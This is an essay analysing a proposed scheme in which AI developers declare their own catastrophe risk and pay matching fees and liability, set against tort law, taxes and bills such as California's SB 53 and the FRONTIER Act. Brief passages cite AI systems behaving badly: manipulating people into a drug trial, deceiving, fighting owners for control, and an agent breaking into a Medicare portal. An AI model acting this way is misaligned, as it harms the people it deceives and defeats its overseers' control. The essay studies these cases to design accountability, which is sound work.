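An honest developer with risk p pays a fee F(p) and, if the harm occurs, liability L(p), so its expected cost is F(p) + pL(p). The slope of this cost is F′(p) + pL′(p) + L(p), and in a truthful scheme the first two terms cancel. The developer therefore saves L(p) for each unit of probability it removes, while the public saves the harm, H. The developer will take the right amount of care only if L equals H at every level of risk.

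But a truthful scheme needs L to fall as the declared risk rises, because otherwise a developer would gain nothing by declaring a higher risk. L can therefore equal the harm at only one level of risk. The table shows how far L departs from the $100 billion harm at other levels under four schedules, all set so that L equals the harm at 1%. The last column shows how much a developer that believes its risk is 1% loses by declaring 0.1%.

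| Schedule | Liability at 10% | Liability at 1% | Liability at 0.1% | Cost of the false declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, t = $10 billion | $77 billion | $100 billion | $123 billion | $140 million |
| Logarithmic, t = $1 billion | $98 billion | $100 billion | $102 billion | $14 million |
| Square-root | $93 billion | $100 billion | $122 billion | $148 million |
| Flat | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | Nothing |

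Under the first schedule, a developer with a 10% risk gains 77 cents for each dollar of expected harm it prevents, while one with a 0.1% risk gains $1.23, so the most dangerous developers have the weakest reason to improve. Cutting t by 90% nearly removes the error but also cuts the penalty for lying by 90%. The square-root schedule does better than the first at high risks, but it penalizes a very dangerous developer less for understating its risk.

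The wrong liability may still do little damage. Suppose that cutting a developer's remaining risk by a hundredth always costs $50 million. The public would want the developer to stop at a risk of 5%, where another such cut would prevent $50 million of expected harm. Under the first schedule, it stops at 6.1%. The extra expected harm, minus what the developer saves on safeguards, is a net loss to the public of about $106 million a year, compared with $5 billion of expected harm at the ideal level.

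This is more complicated if courts would make Tarn pay its victims the full $100 billion anyway. The scheme should then add $23 billion to the bill of a developer that declared a 0.1% risk and subtract $23 billion from the bill of one that declared 10%. Victims would hardly accept less compensation because the developer had declared a higher risk, so the state would have to pay them the missing $23 billion.

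### Developers that cannot pay

These incentives disappear once the harm exceeds what the developer owns. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three safety programmes. The totals below use his costs and risks, and add the price of each programme to the expected loss.

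| Programme | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Public's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer buys the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be far better for the public. A declaration scheme would not change this choice, because the developer can lose at most $5 billion.

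Ramakrishnan uses the example to defend negligence, under which a careful developer may escape liability altogether. If the developer is sure that a court would excuse it after the advanced programme, it will choose that programme for $50 million over the basic one, which has a total cost of $60 million. Negligence therefore helps in this example, but less than he suggests, because even a certain excuse would not persuade the developer to spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme.

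He also warns about the time between a catastrophe and the judgment. A company that expects the judgment to ruin it has little left to lose, so it may rush into something even riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive. The larger the liability, the more companies will be in that position.

### What a study is worth

Developers can also pay to find out how large their risk is. Suppose Tarn puts its risk at 1%, but a study would show that it is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal chances. Under the logarithmic schedule with L₀ at zero, Tarn expects to pay $561 million without the study. With the study, Tarn would declare the figure it found and expect to pay either $79 million or $943 million, an average of $511 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $50 million for the study, even if the results don't reduce the danger.

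Tarn gains from the study because it can buy more relief from liability when it is more likely to need it. With a flat liability, it would pay the same on average with or without the study. Lowering liability as the declared risk rises therefore gives developers an incentive to learn their risk as well as to declare it honestly. A regulator that cuts t to improve the incentive for care weakens both of these incentives.

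The study is worth more if Tarn can act on it. Suppose a safeguard costing $300 million would halve its risk. At a risk of 1%, the safeguard would save Tarn $246 million, so Tarn would not buy it, but at 1.9% it would save $406 million and Tarn would. With this option, Tarn's average cost after a study falls to $458 million, and the study is worth $102 million.

A flat strict liability of $46 billion would also make the study worth about $69 million to Tarn, because Tarn would still learn from it when to buy the safeguard. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) cites two 1992 papers, one by Steven Shavell and one by Shavell and Louis Kaplow, which found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about their risks. Kaplow and Shavell thought that a negligence rule might make companies spend too much on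 learning, because a company that meets the standard of care owes nothing.

Those results assume that companies are risk-neutral and have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that with insurance, a risk-averse company may prefer not to know its risk. Suppose an insurer covers Tarn's whole liability at a fair price and learns whatever Tarn learns. Without a study, Tarn is certain to pay $561 million in fee and premium combined. With a study, it pays either $79 million or $943 million, depending on what the study finds. The average is lower, but the amount is much less predictable.

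How much this matters depends on how much money Tarn has. If a dollar is worth half as much to a company with twice the money, a developer with $54 billion would still want the study, but one with $2 billion would turn it down even if it were free. The regulator may therefore have to require small developers to do studies, or pay for the studies and withhold the results from the insurer.

The study also has to come before the declaration. If Tarn declares 1% in January and learns in June that its risk is 1.9%, it can still use the result to choose safeguards, but it is too late to correct the declaration. The regulator could let developers revise their declarations during the year and charge a new fee for the remaining months, as long as a revision never applies to harm that has already begun.

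### Evidence a court could use

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating their risks and disclosing what they find. A company that tests its product may create evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew of the danger. Evidence that it knew may expose it to punitive damages, which are extra sums that courts award to punish a wrongdoer. A record of careful testing can also help the company in court, but he doubts that this benefit outweighs the legal risk. He considers the problem especially troubling in AI because outsiders depend so heavily on developers to discover what could go wrong.

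The declaration scheme partly addresses his point. Under the scheme's rules, Tarn owes nothing extra for having known about a risk, and it owes less if it declared the risk. But anyone who sued Tarn outside the scheme could still use a 2% filing against it. Suppose Tarn sees a one-half chance that a declaration above 1% would lead a court to add $10 billion in punitive damages after a catastrophe. If Tarn believes its risk is 2%, filing honestly adds $100 million to its expected costs. Declaring 1% instead costs it only $39 million under the scheme, as with the release threshold, so Tarn understates its risk.

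A legislature could prevent this by keeping declarations out of other trials or by abolishing punitive damages for risks that a developer had declared. Ramakrishnan thinks abolishing punitive damages would sacrifice a lot for better information, since compensation alone may leave companies too careless. His objection is weaker here because the regulator can set the scheme's own liability above ordinary compensation.

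The scheme doesn't address the other kind of evidence, which connects a catastrophe to the company that caused it. Suppose investigators could trace every catastrophe Tarn caused back to it if it kept detailed logs of how people used its models, but only half of them if it kept none. If Tarn believes its risk is 1%, it expects to pay $561 million with logs. Without logs, it declares a risk of 0.5% and expects to pay $315 million. Keeping no logs therefore saves it an expected $246 million, about five times what the first study was worth.

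Ramakrishnan gives a similar example about how developers release models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record what customers do with it. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Liability can therefore reward the riskier form of release. He thinks strict liability is worse than negligence here, because under negligence a court might find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

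In the example, doubling the liability of any developer that kept no logs would cancel Tarn's gain, if Tarn could pay. Ramakrishnan lists comparable penalties that legislatures might consider. A developer could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm it caused or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not hiring them. He still doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants independent parties to have the legal power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

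### Developers that are honestly wrong

Even a developer that studies its models and declares what it believes may be far too optimistic. Suppose Tarn faces the earlier schedule, on which a declaration of 1% carries a liability of $100 billion, and sincerely puts its risk at 0.2% when it is really 2%. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the public's expected harm by $1 billion. Tarn expects it to save only $119 million, so it would not pay $500 million for the safeguard.

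The low declaration raises Tarn's liability from $93 billion to $116 billion. That increases its incentive to take care by a quarter, which is too little to offset its tenfold underestimate of the risk.

Its mistake also costs it about $280 million a year on average, compared with declaring 2%. A developer that suspected this would pay for a study. But a developer that is certain of its 0.2% sees nothing to gain from checking, so the scheme gives the most overconfident developers the least encouragement to study their risk.

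A different pair of schedules could, in principle, correct for the optimism. Suppose the regulator thinks every developer's risk is about 1%. It sets the liability at $1 billion ÷ q and the fee at $1 billion × ln(q/0.1%), where 0.1% is the lowest permitted declaration. This pair satisfies the condition for honesty, whereas the same liability with a proportional fee did not. Cutting the risk by a tenth is now worth $105 million to a developer, whether it believes its risk is 0.2% or 2%. That is close to the $100 million that the regulator thinks the cut is worth to the public.

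However, the liability for a declaration of 0.2% is now $500 billion. The regulator also has to supply the 1% figure, so it no longer relies only on what developers know. And a developer whose risk really is 0.2% would spend about five times too much for each bit of risk it removed, because its liability is set as if it had underestimated its risk.

### Taxes, tests and permission

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), the main difficulty is that developers are more optimistic than everyone else and keep their beliefs private. The model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its product to everyone or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it exposes more people. In the second period, the developer releases or withdraws the product.

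Each additional user adds a little harm for everyone. The developer bears only a small share of this harm, so without regulation it releases products that make the public worse off. A tax equal to the damage done to others, collected after the damage occurs, works like strict liability and fixes this problem completely if the developer and the public hold the same beliefs.

It fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose there are 1,000 households and each user pays $100. The regulator expects each user to cause 20 cents of harm to every household, or $200 in all, so it does not want the product released. The developer expects only 5 cents per household, so it expects to pay $50 in tax for each user and releases the product. A developer that was sure its product would do no harm would always release it.

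Collecting the tax in advance works better. If the regulator charges its own estimate of $200 per user before release, the developer loses money on every sale, whatever it believes about the harm to others. Tarn's fee doesn't have this advantage, because it depends on Tarn's own estimate of the risk. If Tarn is too optimistic, its fee and its expected liability are both too low.

But an advance tax does not stop an optimistic developer from testing its product on too many people in the first period. The developer expects the test to go well, so it values the results more than the regulator does. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a further tax that depends on the developer's beliefs can correct this. If the regulator asked developers for their beliefs, though, they would claim to be more pessimistic than they are, because pessimists pay a lower tax.

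A fee with a matching liability is meant to solve a problem close to this one, but Guerreiro and colleagues do not consider combining the two. The taxes they show to fail are proportional to the number of users. They acknowledge that a tax would work as well as direct regulation if it jumped to take all of a developer's revenue when the developer departed from the ideal choice. A scheme that led developers to declare their risk truthfully might therefore reveal the beliefs a regulator needs to set these taxes. It would not make an optimistic developer more cautious, though, and if the regulator used the declarations to set other taxes, developers would have a new reason to misreport.

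They recommend direct control instead. If the regulator is uncertain enough about the harm, it limits how many people may use the product in the first period. After seeing the results, it either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. This achieves the best outcome in their model whatever the developer believes, and it still works if the developer cannot pay for large damages. They cite a precedent in finance: Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms test new products on small groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea.

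The approval rule does so well partly because the model measures the best outcome by the public's beliefs, which the regulator shares, but a real regulator can be wrong. The model also assumes that the regulator can undo a release and that harm is proportional to the number of users. These assumptions are reasonable for misleading content or fraud, but a single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Limits on sales would not have stopped the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because the company was using it internally.

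Guerreiro and colleagues also assume this optimism rather than demonstrating it. They call it natural and cite public disagreement among leading researchers, but some developers have themselves warned of human extinction. The argument requires only that some developers are too optimistic and that the regulator cannot tell which ones.

### Combining rules with liability

Economists used to treat safety rules and liability as alternatives, although governments often use both. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models a weakness in each. Liability makes use of companies' better knowledge of their own risks, but some companies cannot pay damages and others escape lawsuits. A regulator can enforce a minimum level of care, but it cannot tell companies apart, so its rule requires too much care from the safer ones and too little from the more dangerous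 ones. In an extension of the model, the regulator also knows something about the danger that companies do not, so its rule can compensate when they underestimate it.

An example with invented figures shows how the two work together. Three developers could cause catastrophes of $10 billion, $40 billion and $90 billion. Each has a 1% risk of doing so if it spends $100 million on safety, and the risk is inversely proportional to spending, so spending $200 million reduces it to 0.5%. Ideally they would spend $100 million, $200 million and $300 million respectively, and the total cost of safety and expected harm would be $1,200 million. The regulator doesn't know which developer is which, so it has to set one minimum for all three. The table gives the total cost when all three underestimate their risk.

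| Policy | If developers believe 64% of the true risk | If developers believe 25% of the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability only | $1,230 million | $1,500 million |
| Minimum spending only | $1,296 million | $1,296 million |
| Both | $1,225 million | $1,296 million |

If developers are mildly optimistic, the best minimum to combine with liability is $100 million. It affects only the developer with the smallest possible catastrophe, because liability already leads the others to spend at least that much. Without liability, the best minimum would be $216 million. Shavell proves more generally that the rule can usually be less strict when liability also applies. If developers are severely optimistic, the best minimum is again $216 million, and liability doesn't change what they spend because none would choose to spend more than that. The figures for mild and severe optimism also apply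 if developers know their risks but expect to escape 36% or 75% of their liability, respectively.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion about negligence for a different reason, which is that a company often cannot know in advance how much care a court will demand. The working paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), shows that the effect depends on how uncertain the company is. A company with a fairly good idea of the standard takes slightly too much care, because a little more may free it from liability altogether. A company with almost no idea takes too little, because extra care improves its chance of escaping liability only a little.

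A minimum safety rule then raises the company's care towards the ideal level. The best rule sets a minimum below that level, because the threat of a lawsuit leads the company to take more care than the rule requires. If the company would have been too careful without the rule, adding it makes things worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the published paper, found that the argument needs one more mild assumption.

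New technologies seem likely to fall into the uncertain group. Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as their example, and AI would be an equally good one today. A declaration scheme with strict liability avoids this difficulty, but ordinary negligence law would probably still apply to harms the scheme doesn't cover.

Keeping liability alongside the rules also encourages developers to do more than the rules require. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that courts usually treat obeying a regulation as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. They add that a company that ignores its industry's common safety practices may count as negligent even if no regulation requires them.

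Regulation matters even more when money cannot fully make up for the harm, as when an accident kills or seriously injures someone. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that, for such accidents, negligence liability alone gives the wrong incentives if potential victims can affect their own exposure, and that the best policy may combine it with regulation.

If a regulator adds safety rules to a declaration scheme, rules that depend on the declared risk can encourage developers to understate it. Requiring an expensive safeguard only when the declared risk is above 5% would do this, just as a release threshold does. A minimum standard that applies to every developer doesn't affect what they declare.

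Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2004), in *On the optimal use of ex ante regulation and ex post liability*, suggest a way around this. In their model, a company privately knows how much harm it could do, and the regulator offers it a menu of options. Each option combines a required level of care with rewards and penalties, so the company's choice reveals what it knows. This can achieve the best possible outcome if the regulator can verify the company's care. For AI, a developer that declared a high risk might have to install a costly safeguard but get part of the cost back. Liability would then no longer have to provide the right incentive for care at every level of risk, so the regulator could design it mainly to keep declarations honest.

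Hiriart and colleagues find that some inefficiency is unavoidable if the regulator cannot verify how much care a company takes. A company may also hide how much it could pay. *The regulator and the judge* (2008) studies that case and finds it useful both to audit a company's precautions beforehand and to check its assets after an accident. An AI regulator could verify that a developer had hired outside testers or restricted access to its model files, but it would be much harder to verify how thoroughly the developer's own researchers had looked for problems.

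## Which AI proposals and laws already contain parts of the scheme?

Some AI proposals would charge fees that rise with risk, others would add liability after dangerous accidents, and some laws already make developers report on catastrophic risk. But none of them makes a developer's payments depend on its own estimate of the risk. Most leave the estimate to outside experts, juries or auditors, and some use no estimate at all.

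### Fees for risk

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes the fee closest to the scheme's. Developers above a certain level of computing power would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would put a value on the harm from each kind of disaster and estimate its probability by surveying experts and the developers themselves regularly, perhaps every year.

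Trout would pay the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts say the risk is above 1%, but the average prediction was 15%, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. People usually think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so an expert can expect her real opinion to be more common than the group predicts. This works only if she also expects most of the others to answer honestly.

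Developers want low fees, so they have a reason to give low answers. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee, so that the answer affects only its competitors' fees. He counts on rivalry between developers to stop them from agreeing to answer low. That rivalry could also lead them to exaggerate, so he wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents.

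A self-declaration would replace the survey with each developer's estimate of its own risk. Tarn could then lower its fee by making a model safer without using less computing power. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government cover because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators could reduce them only by building smaller plants. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault. But the survey has the large advantage that it can put a price on extinction, because it compares answers with each other rather than with what later happens.

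The AI researcher Nate Soares has argued that a company commits a kind of theft when it risks other people's lives without being able to pay for them. Because the dead cannot collect compensation, he thinks a company should pay people before it takes a risk of causing extinction. He offered this as a moral principle rather than a finished policy.

The amount the industry owed would depend heavily on whose estimate of extinction risk the government used. Suppose the world is worth $2,000 trillion, roughly twenty years of global output, and the industry pays in 77 yearly instalments. If the chance of extinction over those 77 years is 0.38%, the industry owes about $100 billion a year. If the chance is 5%, it owes $1.3 trillion a year. Developers could not set this probability themselves. They would all declare the minimum, because extinction would leave nobody to collect the matching liability.

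*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys a wider range of taxes. Recent American proposals include a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, and Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on others, but they call its probability and expected harm inherently speculative. A corrective tax needs something to measure, and they find nothing suitable for this risk. A self-declaration would give the tax office a number, but that number would be meaningful only if liability were tied to it.

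They also point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, through a procedure called budget reconciliation. That might help enact the fee, but Senate rules restrict the procedure to measures that mainly affect spending or revenue. A liability that may never raise any money might not qualify. Congress could then pass the fee without the liability, and every developer would declare the lowest risk allowed.

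### Damages for accidents that could have been worse

In a Noema essay, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks when their AI systems cause smaller, related harms. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can compensate them, but a more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it had a chance to do much more damage. Weil would add punitive damages to cover that larger risk.

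In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with Filan, Weil gives an illustrative example of a system that, when released, had a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. The expected number of deaths is about 8,100. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American agencies use, the developer took an uninsurable risk worth $81 billion. Punitive damages would divide that amount among the smaller incidents the developer could expect the system to cause, so each would carry $810 million if it could expect 100 of them, or the full $81 billion if it could expect only one.

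The proposal therefore depends on near misses being common. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, but only ten times the maximum if there are ten. He believes insurance policies now reach about $10 billion, so the limits would be $10 trillion and $100 billion.

After hearing experts from both sides, a jury would have to estimate how risky the developer should have believed the system was when it was released, without giving too much weight to the failure that followed. Weil thinks it is enough for juries to be roughly right on average. Trout expects their estimates to be erratic and suspects that companies would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

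A declaration would give the jury a risk estimate made before the accident. But the punitive damages Weil proposes rise with the estimated risk, so developers would declare as little risk as possible if juries could use their declarations. The legislature would therefore have to keep declarations out of these trials, as it would for other punitive damages.

Hanson, the economist who proposed the tax on declared injury costs, would use a formula. Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability* deals with an AI that improves itself very quickly and escapes its owners' control. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, but he wants a policy that costs little if they are wrong. He would make owners strictly liable for lesser accidents that resemble it, with damages of

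D = (M + H) × F^N

Here H is the harm to victims, M is a fixed sum and F is a multiplier greater than 1 (not the fee schedule). N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had a negligent owner, changed its values greatly, fought its owner for control or stole property.

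Hanson does not set values for M and F. Suppose M is $10 million and F is 3, and an AI agent with a wide range of skills deceives a bank and steals $40 million. Four signs apply, so its owner owes $50 million × 81, or $4.05 billion. If all eight signs applied, the owner would owe $328 billion. Hanson would require owners to insure against such debts. Most of the amount in excess of the harm would go to a much broader group than the victims.

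Under this formula, the legislature picks M and F and a court counts the signs, so nobody has to estimate a probability. But each sign triples the bill in this example, so the owner could save $2.7 billion by persuading the court that the agent had not meant to deceive anyone. The regulator also learns nothing about which developers are dangerous until an accident happens. Declarations could provide that information earlier if developers declared their chance of causing an accident with, say, at least four signs. Such accidents should be more common than catastrophes, so they would test the declarations sooner.

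The model bill from the Future of Life Institute doesn't need a risk estimate either, because the developer must pay for the harm it caused, no matter how large anyone thought the risk was. The bill exempts businesses that only use or resell an AI model, and it voids any contract in which such a business promises to cover the developer's liability. A declaration scheme could add its fee and extra liability to these rules without changing what victims receive.

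### What developers already have to report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises its main duties. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. The developer must also report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risk from internal use of its models. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports.

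The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would create national rules of the same kind.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Bill |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Requires a probability of catastrophe? | No | No | No |
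| Highest fine for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million for each day it continues |

The New York fines are those that Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced when she signed the law in December 2025.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private assessor to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. For example, if a model will bring $5 billion in benefits and might cause a $100 billion catastrophe, it passes if the probability of the catastrophe is below 5%. The assessor therefore has to judge whether the probability is above or below that level, but the bill doesn't require it to write down an estimate.

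The assessor also risks little money if it is wrong. It could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be unsafe, but victims could sue it only for wilful misconduct. The bill's registration fee covers only administrative costs, so a developer would pay no more to register a dangerous model than a safe one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of harm, although they may answer in words such as "unlikely". Kodama and Chen note that the code also asks companies to give their risk staff incentives to estimate risk correctly. A declaration scheme would give the company as a whole the same incentive.

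The American rules on false statements are weak protection against a developer that declares a probability it doesn't believe. California and the FRONTIER Act both excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith, and the FRONTIER Act punishes only inaccuracies that the developer knew about. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would be small beside the $140 million that Tarn expects to lose under the logarithmic schedule if it declares 0.1% when it believes 1%. The federal fine could reach $365 million for a statement that stayed false for a year, but the government would first have to prove that Tarn's managers knew it was false.

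The bill has made little visible progress since Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

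Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

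If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would bar states from imposing their own disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers about catastrophic risk. A state then probably could not require developers to declare a probability, since that is a disclosure about catastrophic risk. The Act's list of barred subjects does not include liability, so a state might still be able to pass the Future of Life Institute's bill.

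### Defining the event and measuring the harm

A law would first have to define an event that a court can recognise afterwards. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The Future of Life Institute adds up the harm over twelve months, and its thresholds are 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

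The two definitions can classify the same events differently. If criminals use Tarn's models in 150 separate attacks in one year, each destroying $10 million of equipment, the total damage of $1.5 billion is a catastrophe under the model bill but not under the FRONTIER Act. Tarn might honestly declare 5% under one definition and 0.5% under the other. The model bill also counts any "significant disruption of critical infrastructure", which is probably too vague for anyone to put a probability on.

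Counting deaths is fairly easy, but adding them to property damage requires putting a dollar value on each life. At $10 million a life, the model bill's threshold of 100 deaths equals its $1 billion threshold for property. Weil says in Filan's interview that courts usually award less than that for a death, partly because they don't count what a person's life was worth to the person who lost it. How courts value deaths would matter most if developers declared an amount of harm, because the court would then have to value the whole disaster. If developers declared a probability instead, the court would only have to decide whether the harm passed the threshold.

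But a huge sum would depend on that decision. Under the logarithmic schedule at $100 million per percentage point, a developer that had declared a 1.5% risk would owe $42 billion for an incident that did $1.01 billion of damage and nothing for one that did $0.99 billion. The developer would therefore spend heavily to dispute a $20 million difference in the damage estimate.

The law could avoid this by phasing the liability in. For example, a developer might owe nothing extra for damage below $0.5 billion, the full amount above $1.5 billion, and a proportionate share in between. A $1 billion incident would then count as half an event, and reducing the damage estimate by $20 million would save the developer about $0.8 billion. The honest declaration would be the expected fraction of an event. A developer that saw a 1% chance of a $1 billion incident and a 1% chance of a $10 billion one would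 declare 1.5%, which would still be its cheapest declaration.

### Several developers and a criminal user

Suppose Tarn trains a model, a second company adapts it for hospitals, and a third sells it. If the model causes a disaster, Weil would let victims sue every company that took part in the dangerous activity. In most states, victims could collect the full damages from one defendant, which could then recover shares from the others. The model bill does the same for developers. This helps victims get compensated, because they don't have to find out which company can pay.

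Sharing the extra liability in this way would distort the declarations. If Tarn believes its risk is 2% but expects to pay only half the extra liability, it will declare 1%. If it instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the other companies would be broke and it would have to pay all of it, it expects to pay three-quarters on average and will declare 1.5%.

Under a better rule, each developer would owe the full amount on its own schedule for any event its models materially contributed to. Tarn would then declare 2%. But the regulator could not simply add up the declarations, because two developers that each declared 2% might be describing the same disaster.

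Causation is harder to prove when criminals use a model. Suppose that an attack on a power grid has a 10% chance of success without Tarn's model and a 15% chance with it. One in three successful attacks that used the model would then have failed without it. American civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and a one-in-three chance doesn't meet that standard. Tarn would therefore never pay, and it would leave such attacks out of its declaration. If it owed a third of the liability for each successful attack, it would declare exactly the risk that its model adds.

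For attacks with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, the FRONTIER Act uses a simpler test, which is whether the model provided help that was not publicly available. Information counts as publicly available if anyone could find much the same thing from a source other than an AI model. Tarn therefore couldn't excuse itself by showing that a competitor's model would have given the same answer.

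Models with published weights need a longer period of cover because the developer cannot recall the copies. The model bill makes the developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. A declaration scheme would have to collect a declaration and a fee for each of those years, even if the developer had stopped selling the model.

Some causes of harm are too indirect for any of these rules to cover. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes details of its system, helping other developers catch up. The leading companies might then rush out unsafe products to stay ahead. If one of those products caused a disaster, nobody could plausibly sue the company that published the details, so that company would have no reason to include this risk in its declaration.

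### How large the extra liability can be

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that the limit may be as low as one to one when the compensation is substantial. It said higher ratios may be allowed when especially bad conduct causes little economic loss.

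The table applies that ratio to several of the examples. It assumes that Weil's near miss did $5 million of harm.

| Example | Compensation | Extra liability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's near miss, one of 100 | $5 million | $810 million | 162 |
| Hanson's formula with four signs | $40 million | $4.01 billion | 100 |
| Logarithmic schedule, 1% declared, smaller catastrophe | $1 billion | $46 billion | 46 |
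| Ten times the excess harm, nothing declared | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10 |
| Logarithmic schedule, 1% declared, larger catastrophe | $100 billion | $46 billion | 0.46 |

If courts treated these sums as ordinary punitive damages, only the last would clearly be within single digits. Weil acknowledges that current law also generally requires malice or recklessness, which he would need to change. The Supreme Court has let juries consider harm that could have happened, which helps him. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it said that juries may not punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case, and most of the people killed by an uninsurable catastrophe would not be part of it. Trout thinks Weil's proposal may violate due process.

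Legislatures have more freedom when they set damages by statute. American antitrust law and the law against defrauding the federal government both triple the victim's damages. Fixed statutory sums can be much larger relative to the harm. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld awards of $75 each to two railway passengers who had each been overcharged 66 cents, a ratio of about 114. It asked only whether the penalty was "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned to the offense".

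In 2012 a federal appeals court applied this older, more lenient test and upheld damages of $222,000 against a woman who had shared 24 songs online. Courts limit punitive damages partly because a defendant cannot know in advance what a jury will award, whereas the amount of statutory damages is written in the law. A published liability schedule gives even clearer notice, because the developer chooses which row of the schedule applies to it.

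So Congress should put the schedule in the statute and leave the jury no discretion over it. Some constitutional risk would remain. If the money went to the treasury and a court saw it as a punishment, the Constitution's ban on excessive fines would apply, and $46 billion might look grossly disproportionate for a company that had been careful. The government could reply that it isn't punishing the developer, which chose to pay a lower fee in January in return for a larger bill after a catastrophe. No court has ruled on such an arrangement. Subtracting the same amount from every liability, as in the reduced schedule, would lower the ratios without changing which declaration is cheapest.

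### Why nobody has to prove a lie

The government also doesn't have to accuse the developer of anything, which helps because an accusation would be very hard to prove. Suppose Tarn declares a 0.1% risk and a catastrophe follows. Tarn may have been right and unlucky, or the risk may really have been 2% and Tarn either misjudged it or lied. The table starts from one set of beliefs that a judge might hold before the accident.

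| Explanation | Judge's belief before | Chance of a catastrophe that year | Judge's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn was honest and right | 50% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Tarn was honest but wrong | 45% | 2% | 86% |
| Tarn lied | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The accident is strong evidence that the declared number was too low. But it would have been just as likely whether Tarn was mistaken or lying, so the judge still thinks a mistake is nine times as likely as a lie. To prove a lie, prosecutors would need other evidence, such as an internal memo with a different number.

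Under the declaration scheme, the court decides only whether the defined event happened and whether Tarn's models contributed to it. The number Tarn filed then determines how much it owes. Car insurance works similarly. A driver who chooses a lower premium pays more of the cost after a crash, whether or not she expected to have one.

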